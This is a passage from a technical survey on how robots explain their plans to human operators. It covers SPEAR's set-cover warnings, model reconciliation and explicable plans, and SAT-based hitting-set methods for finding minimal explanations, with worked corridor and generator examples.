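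Tabrez and colleagues illustrate overstatement with a map on which some squares of a central hallway are burning. The available vocabulary has a phrase for the whole hallway but none for parts of it. After hearing "The center hallway is on fire", the simulated person wrongly believes that several other squares are burning, but still takes the best route. A method that requires an exact description fails here because no combination of phrases matches the burning squares.

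This is also why most of SPEAR's advice is about where not to go. A warning can have imprecise boundaries, since it only has to cover the bad squares and exclude the good route. Advice to follow a particular route needs phrases that identify that route. The integer program can also handle advice about good places if the penalty is reversed, but Tabrez and colleagues point out that such advice generally needs more precise language.

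### When the vocabulary is not good enough

The integer program has three possible outcomes. In the first, it finds a cover with a total below *L*, and SPEAR gives the warning.

Sometimes there is no cover. If the designers had written no phrase that included the kitchen, no warning could satisfy the constraint. SPEAR would then return no warning at all, even though a partial one about the copy room might be better than none.

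A total above *L* means that a cover exists but also condemns part of the desired route. Suppose that "the ground floor is on fire" is the only phrase available, at 101. SPEAR then looks for a different route that would fit the words it has:

1. It finds the states on the desired route that the warning covers, in this case the lobby.
2. It pretends that those states are dangerous by giving them a large negative reward.
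3. It plans again and finds another route, say an outside staircase at the back.
4. It runs the whole procedure again with the new route.

The lobby is no longer on the desired route, so the same phrase now has a cost of 1. The visitor hears that the ground floor is on fire and takes the back stairs. They walk further than necessary because the robot did not have the words to describe a shorter route.

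SPEAR repeats this search until it finds a cheap cover or finds that no cover exists. If the lobby is the only way out, rerouting cannot help, and someone has to supply a more precise phrase. Tabrez and colleagues describe the repeated search as a contingency for imprecise language. It could also keep designers from noticing a bad vocabulary, because the system still produces usable warnings and the only symptom is that people take longer routes.

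### Are 10,000 phrases really more than 10 predicates?

Tabrez and colleagues found a cheap cover, where one existed, within 50 seconds from nearly 10,000 phrases. They report that the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, which Hayes and Shah used, takes 60 to 120 seconds with only 10 predicates on similar hardware. Both figures date from 2021. They put the gain at several orders of magnitude in the 2021 version of their paper, but at one order of magnitude in the 2025 version.

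The two counts probably measure different things. A phrase in SPEAR can join several base predicates with "and", as in "in the central hallway and has a fire extinguisher". With *n* base predicates there are up to 2ⁿ − 1 such combinations, which is 8,191 for 13 base predicates and 16,383 for 14. If the 10,000 phrases included every combination, they would come from about 13 base predicates, compared with 10 for Quine-McCluskey. Quine-McCluskey also considers negated predicates, so its 10 predicates give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible conditions. On this reading, Quine-McCluskey, the slower method, searched about six times as many candidates.

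The 2021 test started with 100 base predicates and added 10 at a time. A hundred base predicates have about 10³⁰ combinations, too many for any program to list, so the 10,000 phrases were most likely a selection. Tabrez and colleagues do not break the figure down, but 140 base predicates and all their pairs, for instance, would make 9,870. If the selection was something like this, SPEAR's vocabulary was about 14 times as large as its rival's, not 1,000 times, and SPEAR reached that size partly by ignoring longer combinations.

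SPEAR also works out which phrases are true in which states before the timing starts, so its measured time leaves out some of the work. Its problem is easier too, because its description only has to rule out one route, while Quine-McCluskey's must exclude every wrong state. And 60 to 120 seconds seems slow for 59,049 conditions. When Boggess, Kraus and Feng timed the same algorithm in 2022, it took 72 milliseconds to answer a question about three robots, so the slow figure may be partly due to the program or the test problem.

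The timings show only that SPEAR can pick an imprecise warning from a vocabulary too large for Quine-McCluskey. Nobody has shown that it would be much faster at finding exact rules. Boggess and colleagues still used Quine-McCluskey in 2026 because their explanations had to distinguish one task from all the others.

Tabrez (2024), in *Autonomous Policy Explanations for Effective Human-Machine Teaming*, considered the method fast enough to use during a task. Fifty seconds to process 10,000 phrases is a long time during a building fire, but few buildings need that many phrases. If the time is roughly proportional to the number of phrases, 1,000 phrases would take about 5 seconds.

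### Why an NP-hard problem grew in a straight line

In the experiments, SPEAR's computing time grew linearly with the number of phrases. This seems odd because the problem is a version of set cover, which is NP-hard.

A set cover problem has two sizes, the number of sets and the number of elements to cover. In SPEAR, the sets are phrases and the elements are dangerous states. *The Set Cover Conjecture and Subgraph Isomorphism with a Tree Pattern* (2017) gives the running times of two standard methods for *m* sets and *n* elements. Trying every combination of sets takes time proportional to *n*·2ᵐ, which is far too long for 10,000 phrases. Dynamic programming takes time proportional to *m*·*n*·2ⁿ.

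Dynamic programming keeps a table with one entry for each subset of the dangerous states, so four dangerous states need 16 entries. Each entry records the cover with the lowest total penalty found so far. The program goes through the phrases one at a time and checks whether each improves any entry. In the example, the entry for all four states has a penalty of 4 after the two exact phrases. "The north wing is on fire" lowers it to 1, and "the ground floor is on fire", with a penalty of 101, doesn't change it.

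The running time grows linearly with the number of phrases, because each phrase adds one pass through the table, but each extra dangerous state doubles the size of the table. With 10 dangerous states and 10,000 phrases, the formula gives about 100 million steps, which a modern computer can do in seconds. With 40 dangerous states, the table would have more than a trillion entries.

SPEAR uses an off-the-shelf optimiser rather than this table, so the formula does not guarantee its speed. The same logic probably still explains the straight line, because the tests added phrases but had few dangerous states. Each simulated walk ends as soon as the score reaches the threshold, so it adds at most one dangerous state. In the evacuations with uncertain movement, where the simulated person took the intended step 85% of the time, SPEAR simulated 10 walks, so it had at most 10 states to cover.

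The exponential growth in the number of elements has survived recent work. *An algorithm for k-set cover* (2026) gives a method for sets with at most *k* elements each, with a running time of

2^((1 − 1/*k* + O(1/*k*^(3/2)))·*n*)

When each set has at most 10 elements, the exponent for 40 elements falls from 40 to 36, ignoring the small last term. That makes the method about 16 times faster, but a few additional dangerous states would cancel the gain.

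Tabrez and colleagues also fixed the vocabulary at 100 base predicates and enlarged the building. Running time grew polynomially with the number of squares, and they concluded that simplifying the map matters more than trimming the vocabulary, the opposite of what earlier researchers had expected. On maps that needed the repeated search, running time was again roughly linear in the number of phrases but higher overall. In a world of 80 by 80 squares, it sometimes dropped suddenly when they added phrases, because a new phrase let SPEAR finish in fewer rounds.

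### What SPEAR takes for granted

In simulated evacuations on maps of 25 by 25 squares, SPEAR's warnings substantially raised the simulated person's score, both with and without random movement. But the simulated person understood every phrase, believed it at once and replanned perfectly. The result shows that the optimisation works under SPEAR's assumptions, but testing those assumptions requires human participants. Tabrez and colleagues ran one small study of how people rate imprecise wording and another of what they learn from it.

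The assumption that a vocabulary already exists may take the most work to meet in practice, because someone has to write the predicates, attach phrases to them and set their costs for each new building or task. Tabrez acknowledged in 2024 that explanation methods of this kind need extensive hand engineering and are sensitive to changes in the environment, and hoped that foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) would help. The 2025 paper proposes using large language models to write the predicates and make the fixed sentence templates more conversational, but leaves both to future research.

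The listener must also attach roughly the same meaning to each phrase as the robot does. If so, the two can represent the world differently, as Tabrez and colleagues demonstrated with two robots. One was clearing a table and treated everything on it as rubbish. When it reached for an energy drink, the other warned that there was a bad reward when the energy drink was in the trash. The first robot translated the sentence into its own coordinates, changed its rewards and made a new plan. A human listener is not guaranteed to share the robot's meanings, since even two people may disagree about where the north wing begins.

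SPEAR also needs a good estimate of the person's beliefs. Tabrez and colleagues accept that a poor estimate will produce poor warnings, and they built the system so that designers can replace the component that makes the estimate. For example, a visitor who walks away from the nearest exit may not know about it, or may be going back for a colleague. If the robot assumes the first when the second is true, it will simulate the wrong route, mark the wrong states as dangerous and possibly fail to mention a fire on the visitor's real route. The penalty *L* doesn't prevent this, because it covers only the route that SPEAR expects.

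The robot must know the true rewards, as Tabrez and colleagues stated for the 2019 system. It cannot warn about a fire that its sensors have missed. SPEAR also assumes that the environment behaves the same way throughout the exchange, which is a strong assumption for a spreading fire.

Finally, SPEAR assumes that every mistake comes from wrong rewards, and that the person plans well and understands what their actions do. Suppose a visitor heads for a lift without knowing that lifts shut down during a fire alarm. SPEAR could steer them away by calling the lift a bad place, but they would still believe that it works. Similarly, the operator in the corridor example thinks the robot cannot clear rubble, and no statement about good and bad places would correct that.

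## What if the operator has a different picture of the task?

An operator may misjudge a good plan because their map is out of date or because they are wrong about the robot's abilities or goal. Model reconciliation treats these errors as differences between the planner's model of the task and the operator's. It explains a plan by correcting the operator's model until the plan makes sense in it. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues introduced the method in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017). They described earlier explanations as a "soliloquy" because these justified a plan in terms of the planner's own model, as if the listener shared it. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) still describes the problem as bringing the human's model closer to the robot's with minimal changes.

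### Two models and a list of corrections

The method represents each model as a list of statements, such as "there is rubble at the start" or "clearing rubble costs 4 moves". A correction changes one statement in the operator's list to match the planner's.

Let *M*ₚ be the planner's model and *M*ₒ the operator's. *C*(π, *M*) is the cost of plan π in model *M*, and is infinite if the plan does not work there. *C*\*(*M*) is the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The planner's plan is optimal in *M*ₚ, but it puzzles the operator if *C*(π, *M*ₒ) is greater than *C*\*(*M*ₒ). A set of corrections *E* is a complete explanation if

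*C*(π, *M*ₒ + *E*) = *C*\*(*M*ₒ + *E*)

where *M*ₒ + *E* is the operator's model after the corrections. In other words, the plan is now optimal for the operator too.

In the corridor example, the operator expects the robot to take the short corridor. An explanation can make three corrections to the operator's model: there is rubble, the robot can clear it, and clearing it takes 4 moves instead of 1. Including or omitting each correction gives eight possible models.

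| What the operator learns | Best plan in their corrected model | Does the long corridor look best? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Short corridor, 3 moves | No |
| There is rubble | Long corridor, 5 moves | Yes |
| The robot can clear rubble | Short corridor, 3 moves | No |
| Clearing takes 4 moves | Short corridor, 3 moves | No |
| There is rubble, and the robot can clear it | Clear the rubble, then short corridor, 4 moves | No |
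| There is rubble, and clearing takes 4 moves | Long corridor, 5 moves | Yes |
| The robot can clear rubble, and it takes 4 moves | Short corridor, 3 moves | No |
| All three | Long corridor, 5 moves | Yes |

Extra information can make an explanation worse. Telling the operator about the rubble is enough to explain the plan, but an operator who also hears that the robot can clear the rubble will expect the robot to do so in one move and wonder why it doesn't.

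The method requires the plan to be optimal, not just workable, because someone who asks "Why this plan?" is implicitly comparing it with every alternative. This requirement assumes the operator can find the best plan in their own model as well as the planner could, which is doubtful for problems much larger than two corridors. Sarwar questions whether explanations need optimal plans at all. For hybrid systems, which mix discrete decisions with continuous change, optimal planning is undecidable, meaning no program can solve every case.

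### Four kinds of explanation

Chakraborti and colleagues compare four kinds of explanation. They want explanations to be complete, concise, easy to compute and monotonic. An explanation is monotonic if the plan stays optimal no matter which of the remaining corrections the operator learns later.

| Kind | What it contains | In the corridor example | Complete? | Monotonic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
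| Model patch | Every difference between the models | All three corrections | Yes | Yes |
| Plan patch | Only differences about actions in the plan | Nothing | No | No |
| Minimally complete | The fewest corrections that make the plan optimal | There is rubble | Yes | No |
| Minimally monotonic | The fewest that make it optimal and keep it so | There is rubble, and clearing it takes 4 moves | Yes | Yes |

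The plan patch is empty because the plan has only one action, taking the long corridor, and both models agree about that action. The operator is wrong about actions that aren't in the plan. A plan patch can also be too long. In tests on a planetary rover problem with ten differences between the models, the patch included nearly all of them, although one or two were enough to make the plan optimal.

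The minimally complete explanation can stop working when the operator learns more. If they hear about the rubble today and discover next week that the robot can clear it, they will expect the 4-move route, and the detour will look like a mistake again. The monotonic explanation prevents this by giving the real clearing time from the start. It doesn't tell the operator that the robot can clear rubble, but learning this later won't change their opinion of the plan. The guarantee only covers true corrections, so a new false belief could still make the plan look wrong.

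Chakraborti and colleagues give a similar example with a real robot, the Fetch. It has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically. An operator who doesn't know any of this will wonder why the robot tucks its arm, and "moving requires a tucked arm" is a minimally complete explanation. If they later learn that moving also requires a lowered torso, they will think the robot has skipped a step. A monotonic explanation is that tucking the arm lowers the torso and that moving requires a lowered torso. This explanation doesn't contain the shorter one, so a planner that starts with the short version can't always extend it into the smallest monotonic one.

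How much either kind leaves out depends on the problem. With ten random differences in BlocksWorld, a standard test problem about stacking blocks, minimally complete explanations had two or three corrections and monotonic ones had three to five. In a delivery problem with five differences, both kinds had four or five corrections, so they were little or no shorter than a full list.

### Searching through models

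To find a minimally complete explanation, the program starts with the operator's model and tries single corrections, then pairs, and so on. After each change it solves the planning problem again to check whether the plan has become optimal. In the corridor example, it stops as soon as it tries the correction about the rubble. It first tries corrections that concern actions in the planner's plan or the expected plan, because others are less likely to matter.

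The search for a monotonic explanation runs in the opposite direction. It starts with the planner's model and takes away as many corrections as it can without making the plan look wrong:

1. Without the rubble, the short corridor costs 3 moves, so the rubble has to stay.
2. Without the clearing time, the operator expects a 4-move route, so the clearing time has to stay.
3. Without the robot's ability to clear rubble, the long corridor is still best, so the explanation can omit it.

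If removing a correction makes the plan look wrong, the search can skip every larger set of removals that includes that correction. In four BlocksWorld problems with ten differences each, this left 32 to 128 of the 1,024 models to check.

Both searches are slow because every check requires solving a planning problem and the number of models doubles with each difference. In one BlocksWorld problem, the search for a minimally complete explanation took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. This slowness is one reason later researchers turned to logic-based methods.

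Chakraborti and colleagues also tried a check that needs less computation. In the corrected model, the plan must work, each of its actions must contribute something, and either the plan must have a lower cost than before or the operator's expected plan must fail. These conditions don't guarantee that the plan is optimal. In two of the delivery problems, the check accepted three corrections where a complete explanation needed five, so an operator given the shorter explanation would still have had in mind a plan that seemed better than the one being explained.

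### Doing what the operator expects

A planner can sometimes avoid having to explain anything by choosing a plan the operator already expects, which researchers call an explicable plan. The plan has to work in the planner's model, but it needs to be the best plan, or close to it, only in the operator's model. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) describes explanations and expected behaviour as complementary, since both are meant to keep the user's expectations in line with the robot's model.

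In the corridor example, this doesn't help. The robot can't drive through the rubble, and if it clears the rubble first, the operator sees it do something they thought it couldn't. That plan takes two extra moves and requires two corrections instead of one.

In other cases there is a real choice. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, developed a search called MEGA that chooses the plan and the explanation together. It looks for the plan π and corrections *E* that minimise

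|*E*| + α × (*C*(π, *M*ₚ) − *C*\*(*M*ₚ))

The first term is the number of corrections, and the second is the extra cost of the plan multiplied by a weight, α. The plan has to work in the planner's model and be optimal in the operator's corrected one.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati demonstrate the tradeoff in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited* with a search-and-rescue robot that has to photograph part of a collapsed building. The best route goes through walls that have fallen down, and explaining it takes three corrections to the commander's map: two passages are open and another has closed. The robot could instead clear some rubble and follow a route closer to the one the commander expects, which takes only one correction. Suppose the rubble route takes 4 more moves than the best route. It then scores 1 + 4α and the best route scores 3, so MEGA chooses the rubble route if α is below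 0.5 and the best route if α is above 0.5.

A low α suits a robot with a poor radio link, for which messages are hard to send and a few extra moves matter little. If costs are whole numbers and α is greater than the total number of differences, the robot always chooses a lowest-cost plan. Even then, MEGA has an advantage when several plans tie for the lowest cost, because it picks the one that is easiest to explain, whereas the original method explains whichever plan the planner chose.

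The formula doesn't count what the operator learns as a benefit. If the robot clears the rubble and takes the expected route, the commander still doesn't know about the two new passages and might need one of them for the next team. The formula also counts every correction equally, although some are much harder to understand than others.

### When nobody knows the operator's model

The biggest objection to model reconciliation is that the planner doesn't have the operator's model. The 2017 method assumes that it does, and that this model is complete and written in the same formal language as the planner's own. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, call this assumption unrealistic for robots that help disabled people at home, because users would have to describe everything they believe about the robot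 and their surroundings.

The planner can look for an explanation that works for every model the operator might have. Suppose it knows that the operator's map lacks the rubble and that they think clearing takes 1 move, but doesn't know whether they think this robot can clear it. "There is rubble" is enough only if they think the robot can't. "There is rubble, and clearing it takes 4 moves" works in both cases. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation that works in every possible model conformant. It can include things the operator already knows, which the researchers warn may annoy people and reduce their trust. Alternatively, the planner can first ask whether the operator thinks the robot can clear rubble. If they say no, it only has to mention the rubble.

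The number of possible models doubles with each uncertain point, so four uncertain points give 16. The same approach works for a group of operators with different beliefs, since one explanation can cover everyone's models. Sharing one explanation keeps the team's information consistent, but some operators will hear corrections meant for their colleagues.

#### Working out how much detail the operator knows

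An operator's model may be less detailed than the planner's without being wrong. *Using State Abstractions to Compute Personalized Contrastive Explanations for AI Agent Behavior* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) arranges simplified versions of the planner's model in a lattice, a network in which each step up leaves out one more kind of fact. The full model is at the bottom, and a layperson's model might be near the top.

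The planner uses the alternatives an operator suggests to estimate how much they know about the task. In one example, a rover drives to its lander to recharge before it collects a rock sample. A newcomer asks why it doesn't go straight to the rock. That plan only works in models that leave out the battery requirement, so the rover explains that sampling needs a battery level above 75%. An engineer, who already knows about the battery requirement, might instead suggest charging from the solar panels on the way, so the rover explains that the panels are not active.

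If the operator suggests several alternatives, the planner needs the lowest-cost set of facts that rules them all out. This is the set cover problem again, with suggested plans in place of rooms and facts in place of phrases. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete. Their fast method repeatedly picks the fact with the lowest cost per newly excluded plan. They put its worst-case cost at ln *k* times the minimum, where *k* is the largest number of plans that one fact can exclude. This can't be quite right, because the bound is zero when *k* is 1, but the explanation still has a cost. The standard bound for this method is 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/*k* times the minimum, or about 2.1 times when *k* is 4.

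The planner doesn't need to identify the operator's exact model. In this kind of lattice, adding a fact can rule plans out but never makes new ones possible, so an explanation that works for the simplest models consistent with the question also works for the more detailed ones. This argument works only if the operator's model is incomplete rather than false. The corridor operator falsely believes that clearing takes 1 move and so doesn't fit the basic lattice, but Sreedharan and colleagues also describe an extension for users with mistaken beliefs.

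#### Learning what surprises people

The planner can also skip the operator's model and predict their reaction. Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, showed people individual steps of a robot's behaviour, along with various explanatory messages, and asked whether each step made sense. They used the answers to train a decision tree, a program that makes predictions through a series of simple tests. The robot then chooses the set of messages *S* that minimises

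cost of *S* + α × (number of steps that people would still find strange)

In their test, a warehouse robot with a full battery took a detour to a station because it was carrying a fragile box. The researchers discarded data from seven of the 45 participants, who saw nothing strange in the robot's behaviour before any explanation. The decision tree predicted the remaining participants' answers with 93.5% accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret, because if most steps looked normal, a program that always predicted "makes sense" would also score well.

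The tree predicted that "fragile boxes need to be inspected at station 1" would be enough, because people would infer that this box was fragile. The minimally complete explanation is longer because it has to include both facts. An explanation can therefore be shorter than the minimally complete one, at least when the listener can guess what is missing. But the method assumes that new users resemble the people who provided the training data, and the researchers had given everyone in this study the same background information.

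*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) uses an even simpler substitute for a mental model. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions the user expects next. If its next action isn't on the list, the robot gives an explanation and adds the action, so it doesn't explain the same surprise twice. The list determines when the robot explains, which the 2017 method leaves open. But one explanation may not be enough if the robot later does the same thing for a different reason.

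#### Using the operator's words

*PLEASE* (Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2023) proposes asking for the operator's vocabulary instead of their beliefs. A list of familiar terms is easier to obtain than a full model, and the planner can combine it with any other information it has about the operator. The program then removes unfamiliar terms from its explanation through an operation called forgetting, which joins the statements that each term connected.

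For example, a robot might avoid the short corridor for these reasons:

- The robot has wheels.
- There is rubble in the short corridor.
- If there is rubble, the corridor has a low traversability score.
- If the robot has wheels and the score is low, it cannot use the corridor.

An operator doesn't need to know what a traversability score is to understand the explanation. Forgetting the term merges the last two statements into "if the robot has wheels and there is rubble, it cannot use the corridor". This makes the explanation one statement shorter, and its conclusion still follows.

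Forgetting too much can produce an empty explanation, such as "the robot can't use the corridor because it can't use the corridor". Vasileiou and Yeoh's program therefore stops forgetting once the explanation is down to a set maximum length. In one BlocksWorld test, where the operator knew very little, this reduced an explanation from 59 statements to 46, which would still be far too many to read out.

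An operator can also know a word without knowing the facts behind it. The corridor operator knows the words "rubble" and "clear" but is wrong about how long clearing takes. The planner can use a vocabulary to phrase a correction, but it can't use it to find out which corrections the operator needs.

### When the planner is wrong

In the basic method, every correction goes from the planner to the operator. But the operator may be standing in the corridor and see that someone has removed the rubble. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that neither side has a complete model and lets both make corrections in conversation. Belle's *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (2025) uses logic to describe similar exchanges, in which the user may correct the agent's model or suggest actions for its plan.

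Besch and colleagues built a two-way system for a wheelchair with a robotic arm. When a user asks why the robot can't do something, a language model looks for the mismatch in four steps:

1. It checks whether the robot knows this kind of object.
2. It checks whether the action is in fact possible now, in which case the robot says so.
3. It checks whether the robot has located the object in the room.
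4. It checks whether an unmet condition blocks the action. If none does, it concludes that the robot has never learned the action.

The system doesn't need a model of the user because it can infer what they expect from their question. Someone who asks why the robot can't pick up the "greenish cup" must believe that there is one. If the robot replies that the microwave is closed and the user objects that it is open, the system changes the robot's model to match. This fixes errors that an explanation alone could not, but it also lets a mistaken user put a false fact into the robot's model.

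Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded situations, three times each. It was right every time about whether the robot had located an object, but only 79% of the time about unmet conditions. Some of the errors came from the robot's labels. Its database listed a kitchen cabinet under the product name "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes misread as an Ikea bag. Adding a short dictionary of such names raised accuracy to 92%.

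These figures come from a small language model that runs locally, so a stronger one might do better. The task is also easier than the one in the 2017 paper. The system explains why a single action is unavailable and doesn't try to show that a whole plan is optimal, which Besch and colleagues leave to future work.

### Explaining the designer's goals

An operator can understand why a route is the best one available without knowing why better routes are closed. *Who Am I Dealing With?* (Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered, 2025) extends model reconciliation to the person who designed the robot or its surroundings, whose aims may differ from the user's.

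In one example, a robot has to reach a flag and recommends a route that passes several advertisements. The ordinary explanation is that the robot is too wide for a narrow passage on another route. This is true, but the designer put boxes in that passage to narrow it and make the robot pass the advertisements.

The full explanation has three sets of statements:

- The first set corrects the operator's model until the recommended plan is optimal.
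- The second adds any further corrections needed to show that every optimal plan achieves the designer's goal.
- The third describes a change to something under the designer's control, such as removing the boxes, after which at least one optimal plan would not achieve that goal.

The search minimizes the total number of statements across the three sets. If there is no third set, for instance because the designer's choices made no difference to the route, the program returns only the first two. Searching for all three together took 8 to 76 seconds on average in small test problems, compared with less than half a second for a minimally complete explanation.

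Someone has to give the program a suspected goal for the designer and a list of the things the designer could have changed. Caglar and colleagues expect an independent program to do the explaining for the user, since a designer with something to hide is unlikely to provide an explanation. The independent program would have to guess the goal from the robot's behaviour and surroundings.

A wrong guess about the designer's goal can still produce a convincing explanation. For the timing tests, Caglar and colleagues picked a random side effect of each plan and labelled it the designer's goal, and the program found explanations for these invented goals too. The program can show that a design choice leads the robot past the advertisements, but not that the designer made the choice for that reason.

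## How do Boolean encodings find the shortest explanation?

The 2017 search for corrections is slow because it solves a new planning problem for every set of corrections it tries. A later approach writes the planner's model and the operator's model as logical formulas. The claim that the plan is optimal follows from the planner's formula but not from the operator's, and a SAT solver can help find the fewest statements needed to make it follow from the operator's formula too.

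### From a plan to a formula

Henry Kautz and Bart Selman introduced the encoding in 1992. A planner uses it to check whether there is a plan with a given number of steps, *n*. The encoding has one true-or-false variable for each action at each step from 0 to *n* − 1, and one for each fact at each time from 0 to *n*.

Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2022), in *A Logic-Based Explanation Generation Framework for Classical and Hybrid Planning Problems*, use a generator as an example. Turning it on requires a full tank, starts the generator and leaves the tank less than full. Turning it off requires a running generator and makes the fact *has run* true, which is the goal. The plan is to turn the generator on and then off. With two actions at two steps and three facts at three times, the encoding has 4 + 9 = 13 variables. The formula joins six kinds of statement with "and":

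| Kind of statement | Example |
|---|---|
| Initial state | At time 0 the tank is full, and the generator is not running and has not run |
| Goal | At time 2 the generator has run |
| Precondition | If someone turns the generator off at step 0, it is running at time 0 |
| Effect | If someone turns the generator off at step 0, it has run at time 1 |
| No change without a cause | If the generator has not run at time 0 but has run at time 1, someone turned it off at step 0 |
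| One action at a time | Nobody turns the generator on and off at the same step |

The fifth kind prevents a solver from setting the goal to true at the end without any action to achieve it. With all six kinds, the formula is satisfiable exactly when a plan of *n* steps exists, and the action variables the solver sets to true are the plan.

Length here means the number of actions, so every action counts the same. Encoding the corridor example would require splitting the long corridor into five one-move actions.

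The two-step plan is optimal if no shorter plan reaches the goal, which means that the generator cannot have run at time 0 or time 1. In general, if *g*ₜ stands for "the goal holds at time *t*", the claim is

φ = not *g*₀ and not *g*₁ and ... and not *g*ₙ₋₁

To test whether this claim follows from a model, the program adds the claim's opposite to the model and calls a SAT solver. If the result is unsatisfiable, the claim follows. For the generator, the opposite is "it has run at time 0 or at time 1". The initial state rules out time 0. For it to have run at time 1, someone would have had to turn the generator off at step 0, which requires it to be running at time 0, and it isn't.

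The plan also has to work, which it does if the formula has at least one solution in which the plan's actions and the final goal are all true. The claim that the plan is optimal, however, has to hold in every solution. Vasileiou, Yeoh and Son (2020) point out in *On the Relationship Between KR Approaches for Explainable Planning* that the operator must accept that a plan works before they can accept that it is the best one.

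### Conflicts and repairs

*On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh, 2021) defines the task for any two sets of clauses, from planning or elsewhere. The claim φ follows from the planner's clauses *K*ₚ but not from the operator's clauses *K*ₒ. The program looks for a set of clauses *E*, drawn from both, such that φ follows from *K*ₒ and *E* together and *E* has as few clauses as possible that are new to the operator. These new clauses are the update. The aim is the same as for a minimally complete explanation, but the method counts clauses instead of corrections to a planning model.

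The paper's example has five planner clauses and the claim *a*. The letters have no meaning in the paper, but suppose they describe a robot with a choice of two corridors:

| Clause | Formula | Possible meaning |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | *a* or *b* | The robot takes the long corridor or the short one |
| C2 | not *b*, or *c* | If it takes the short corridor, the door there is open |
| C3 | not *c* | The door is not open |
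| C4 | not *b*, or *d* | If it takes the short corridor, the ramp there is in place |
| C5 | not *d* | The ramp is not in place |

The operator has two clauses. D1 is the same as C3, so they know the door is shut. D2 is an unrelated fact, *f*, for example that the lights are on. They don't know why the robot has to take the long corridor.

If the program adds "not *a*" to all these clauses, they contradict one another. A minimal unsatisfiable set is a set of clauses that cannot all be true, but could be if any one of them were dropped. If "not *a*" and the operator's own clauses are fixed, there are two minimal sets of clauses the planner could add to complete a contradiction, {C1, C2} and {C1, C4, C5}. Each is a possible explanation. The first is that the robot has to take one of the corridors and the short one needs an open door. The second is that the robot has to take one of the corridors,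 the short one needs a ramp, and there is no ramp.

A minimal correction set is a set of clauses whose removal makes the rest consistent, with no clause removed unnecessarily. The example has three: {C1}, {C2, C4} and {C2, C5}. Without C1, the robot would not have to take either corridor. Without C2 and C4, it could take the short corridor even though the door is shut and there is no ramp.

An explanation has to include at least one clause from every correction set, because if it misses one, the operator could still doubt the claim. A set that meets this requirement is called a hitting set. Raymond Reiter showed in 1987 that the minimal unsatisfiable sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the correction sets, and vice versa. {C1, C2} and {C1, C4, C5} both include at least one clause from each of the three correction sets. {C1, C4} does not prove the claim, because it has no clause from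 {C2, C5}.

This is set cover with the sets and elements exchanged. In the earlier warning example, each phrase covered a set of rooms. One could instead list the phrases that cover each room. Room 1's list would contain "the ground floor" and "the north half", room 5's would contain only "the north half", and so on. Covering every room then means choosing at least one phrase from every list. In the corridor problem, the correction sets are the lists and the clauses are the phrases. C1 covers one correction set and C2 covers the other two.

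### Algorithm 2 on five clauses

If the program had all the correction sets, it would only have to solve a set cover problem. But their number can grow exponentially with the number of clauses, so the paper's Algorithm 2 finds them one at a time and stops as soon as it has enough. It extends a 2015 method by Ignatiev and colleagues that works on a single set of clauses. Its 15 lines do the following:

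- **Line 1** starts an empty list of correction sets, *R*.
- **Lines 2 and 3** sort the planner's clauses. C3 is fixed because the operator shares it, and C1, C2, C4 and C5 are candidates.
- **Lines 4 to 6** check whether the planner's and operator's clauses contradict each other. If so, the program removes a minimal correction set from the operator's side. Otherwise it could "prove" any claim, since everything follows from a contradiction. The example has no such conflict.
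- **Line 7** starts a loop.
- **Lines 8 and 9** find a smallest hitting set of *R* and take its clauses as the trial explanation.
- **Line 10** adds the trial explanation and the opposite of the claim to the operator's clauses and calls a SAT solver.
- **Lines 11 and 12** apply if the result is unsatisfiable. The program drops any operator clauses that the proof doesn't need and returns the rest with the explanation.
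- **Lines 13 to 15** apply if the result is satisfiable. The program finds a new correction set, adds it to *R* and goes back to line 8.

The example takes three rounds:

| Round | Correction sets in *R* | Trial explanation | Can "not *a*" still be true? | New correction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Nothing | Yes | {C2, C4} |
| 2 | {C2, C4} | C2 | Yes | {C1} |
| 3 | {C2, C4}, {C1} | C1, C2 | No | None needed |

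To find a correction set, the program starts with the trial explanation and keeps adding planner clauses as long as they are all consistent together. *Hypergraph Neural Networks Accelerate MUS Enumeration* (2026) describes this standard operation, called "grow". In round 1, the program can add C1 and C5. The robot must then be in the short corridor, with a shut door and no ramp, so adding either C2 or C4 would cause a contradiction. C2 and C4 therefore form the correction set.

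In round 3, C1 and "not *a*" imply that the robot is in the short corridor. C2 then requires an open door, but the operator knows the door is shut. The program returns C1, C2 and D1. Since the operator already has D1, the update is {C1, C2}.

In round 3, {C1, C4} is also a smallest hitting set. If the program had tried it, the test would have failed and revealed the remaining correction set, {C2, C5}. The next round would then have produced {C1, C2}, so how the program breaks the tie affects the running time but not the size of the answer.

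The first trial explanation that works is always as small as possible, because every explanation has to hit all the correction sets, including those already in *R*, and no set smaller than the trial explanation hits even those in *R*. In the example, the program needed only two of the three correction sets to establish this. The program also never finds the same correction set twice, because a new correction set contains no clauses from the current trial explanation, while every set already in *R* contains at least one.

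The same argument makes the result easy to check. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) uses this kind of method to find the fewest clues that refute a false claim about a logic puzzle. For its harder items, it lists correction sets for which no smaller group of clues includes at least one clue from every set, so anyone can confirm the minimum without repeating the search.

Vasileiou and colleagues adapt Algorithm 2 for planning. The proof has to come entirely from the planner's model, so the program uses only the shared clauses instead of all the operator's clauses. It also first checks whether the plan works in the operator's model and adds any missing actions. The guarantee of a smallest set therefore covers only the proof of optimality. The count also leaves out the false beliefs that lines 5 and 6 remove, although the operator presumably needs to be told about those too.

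### The cost of the guarantee

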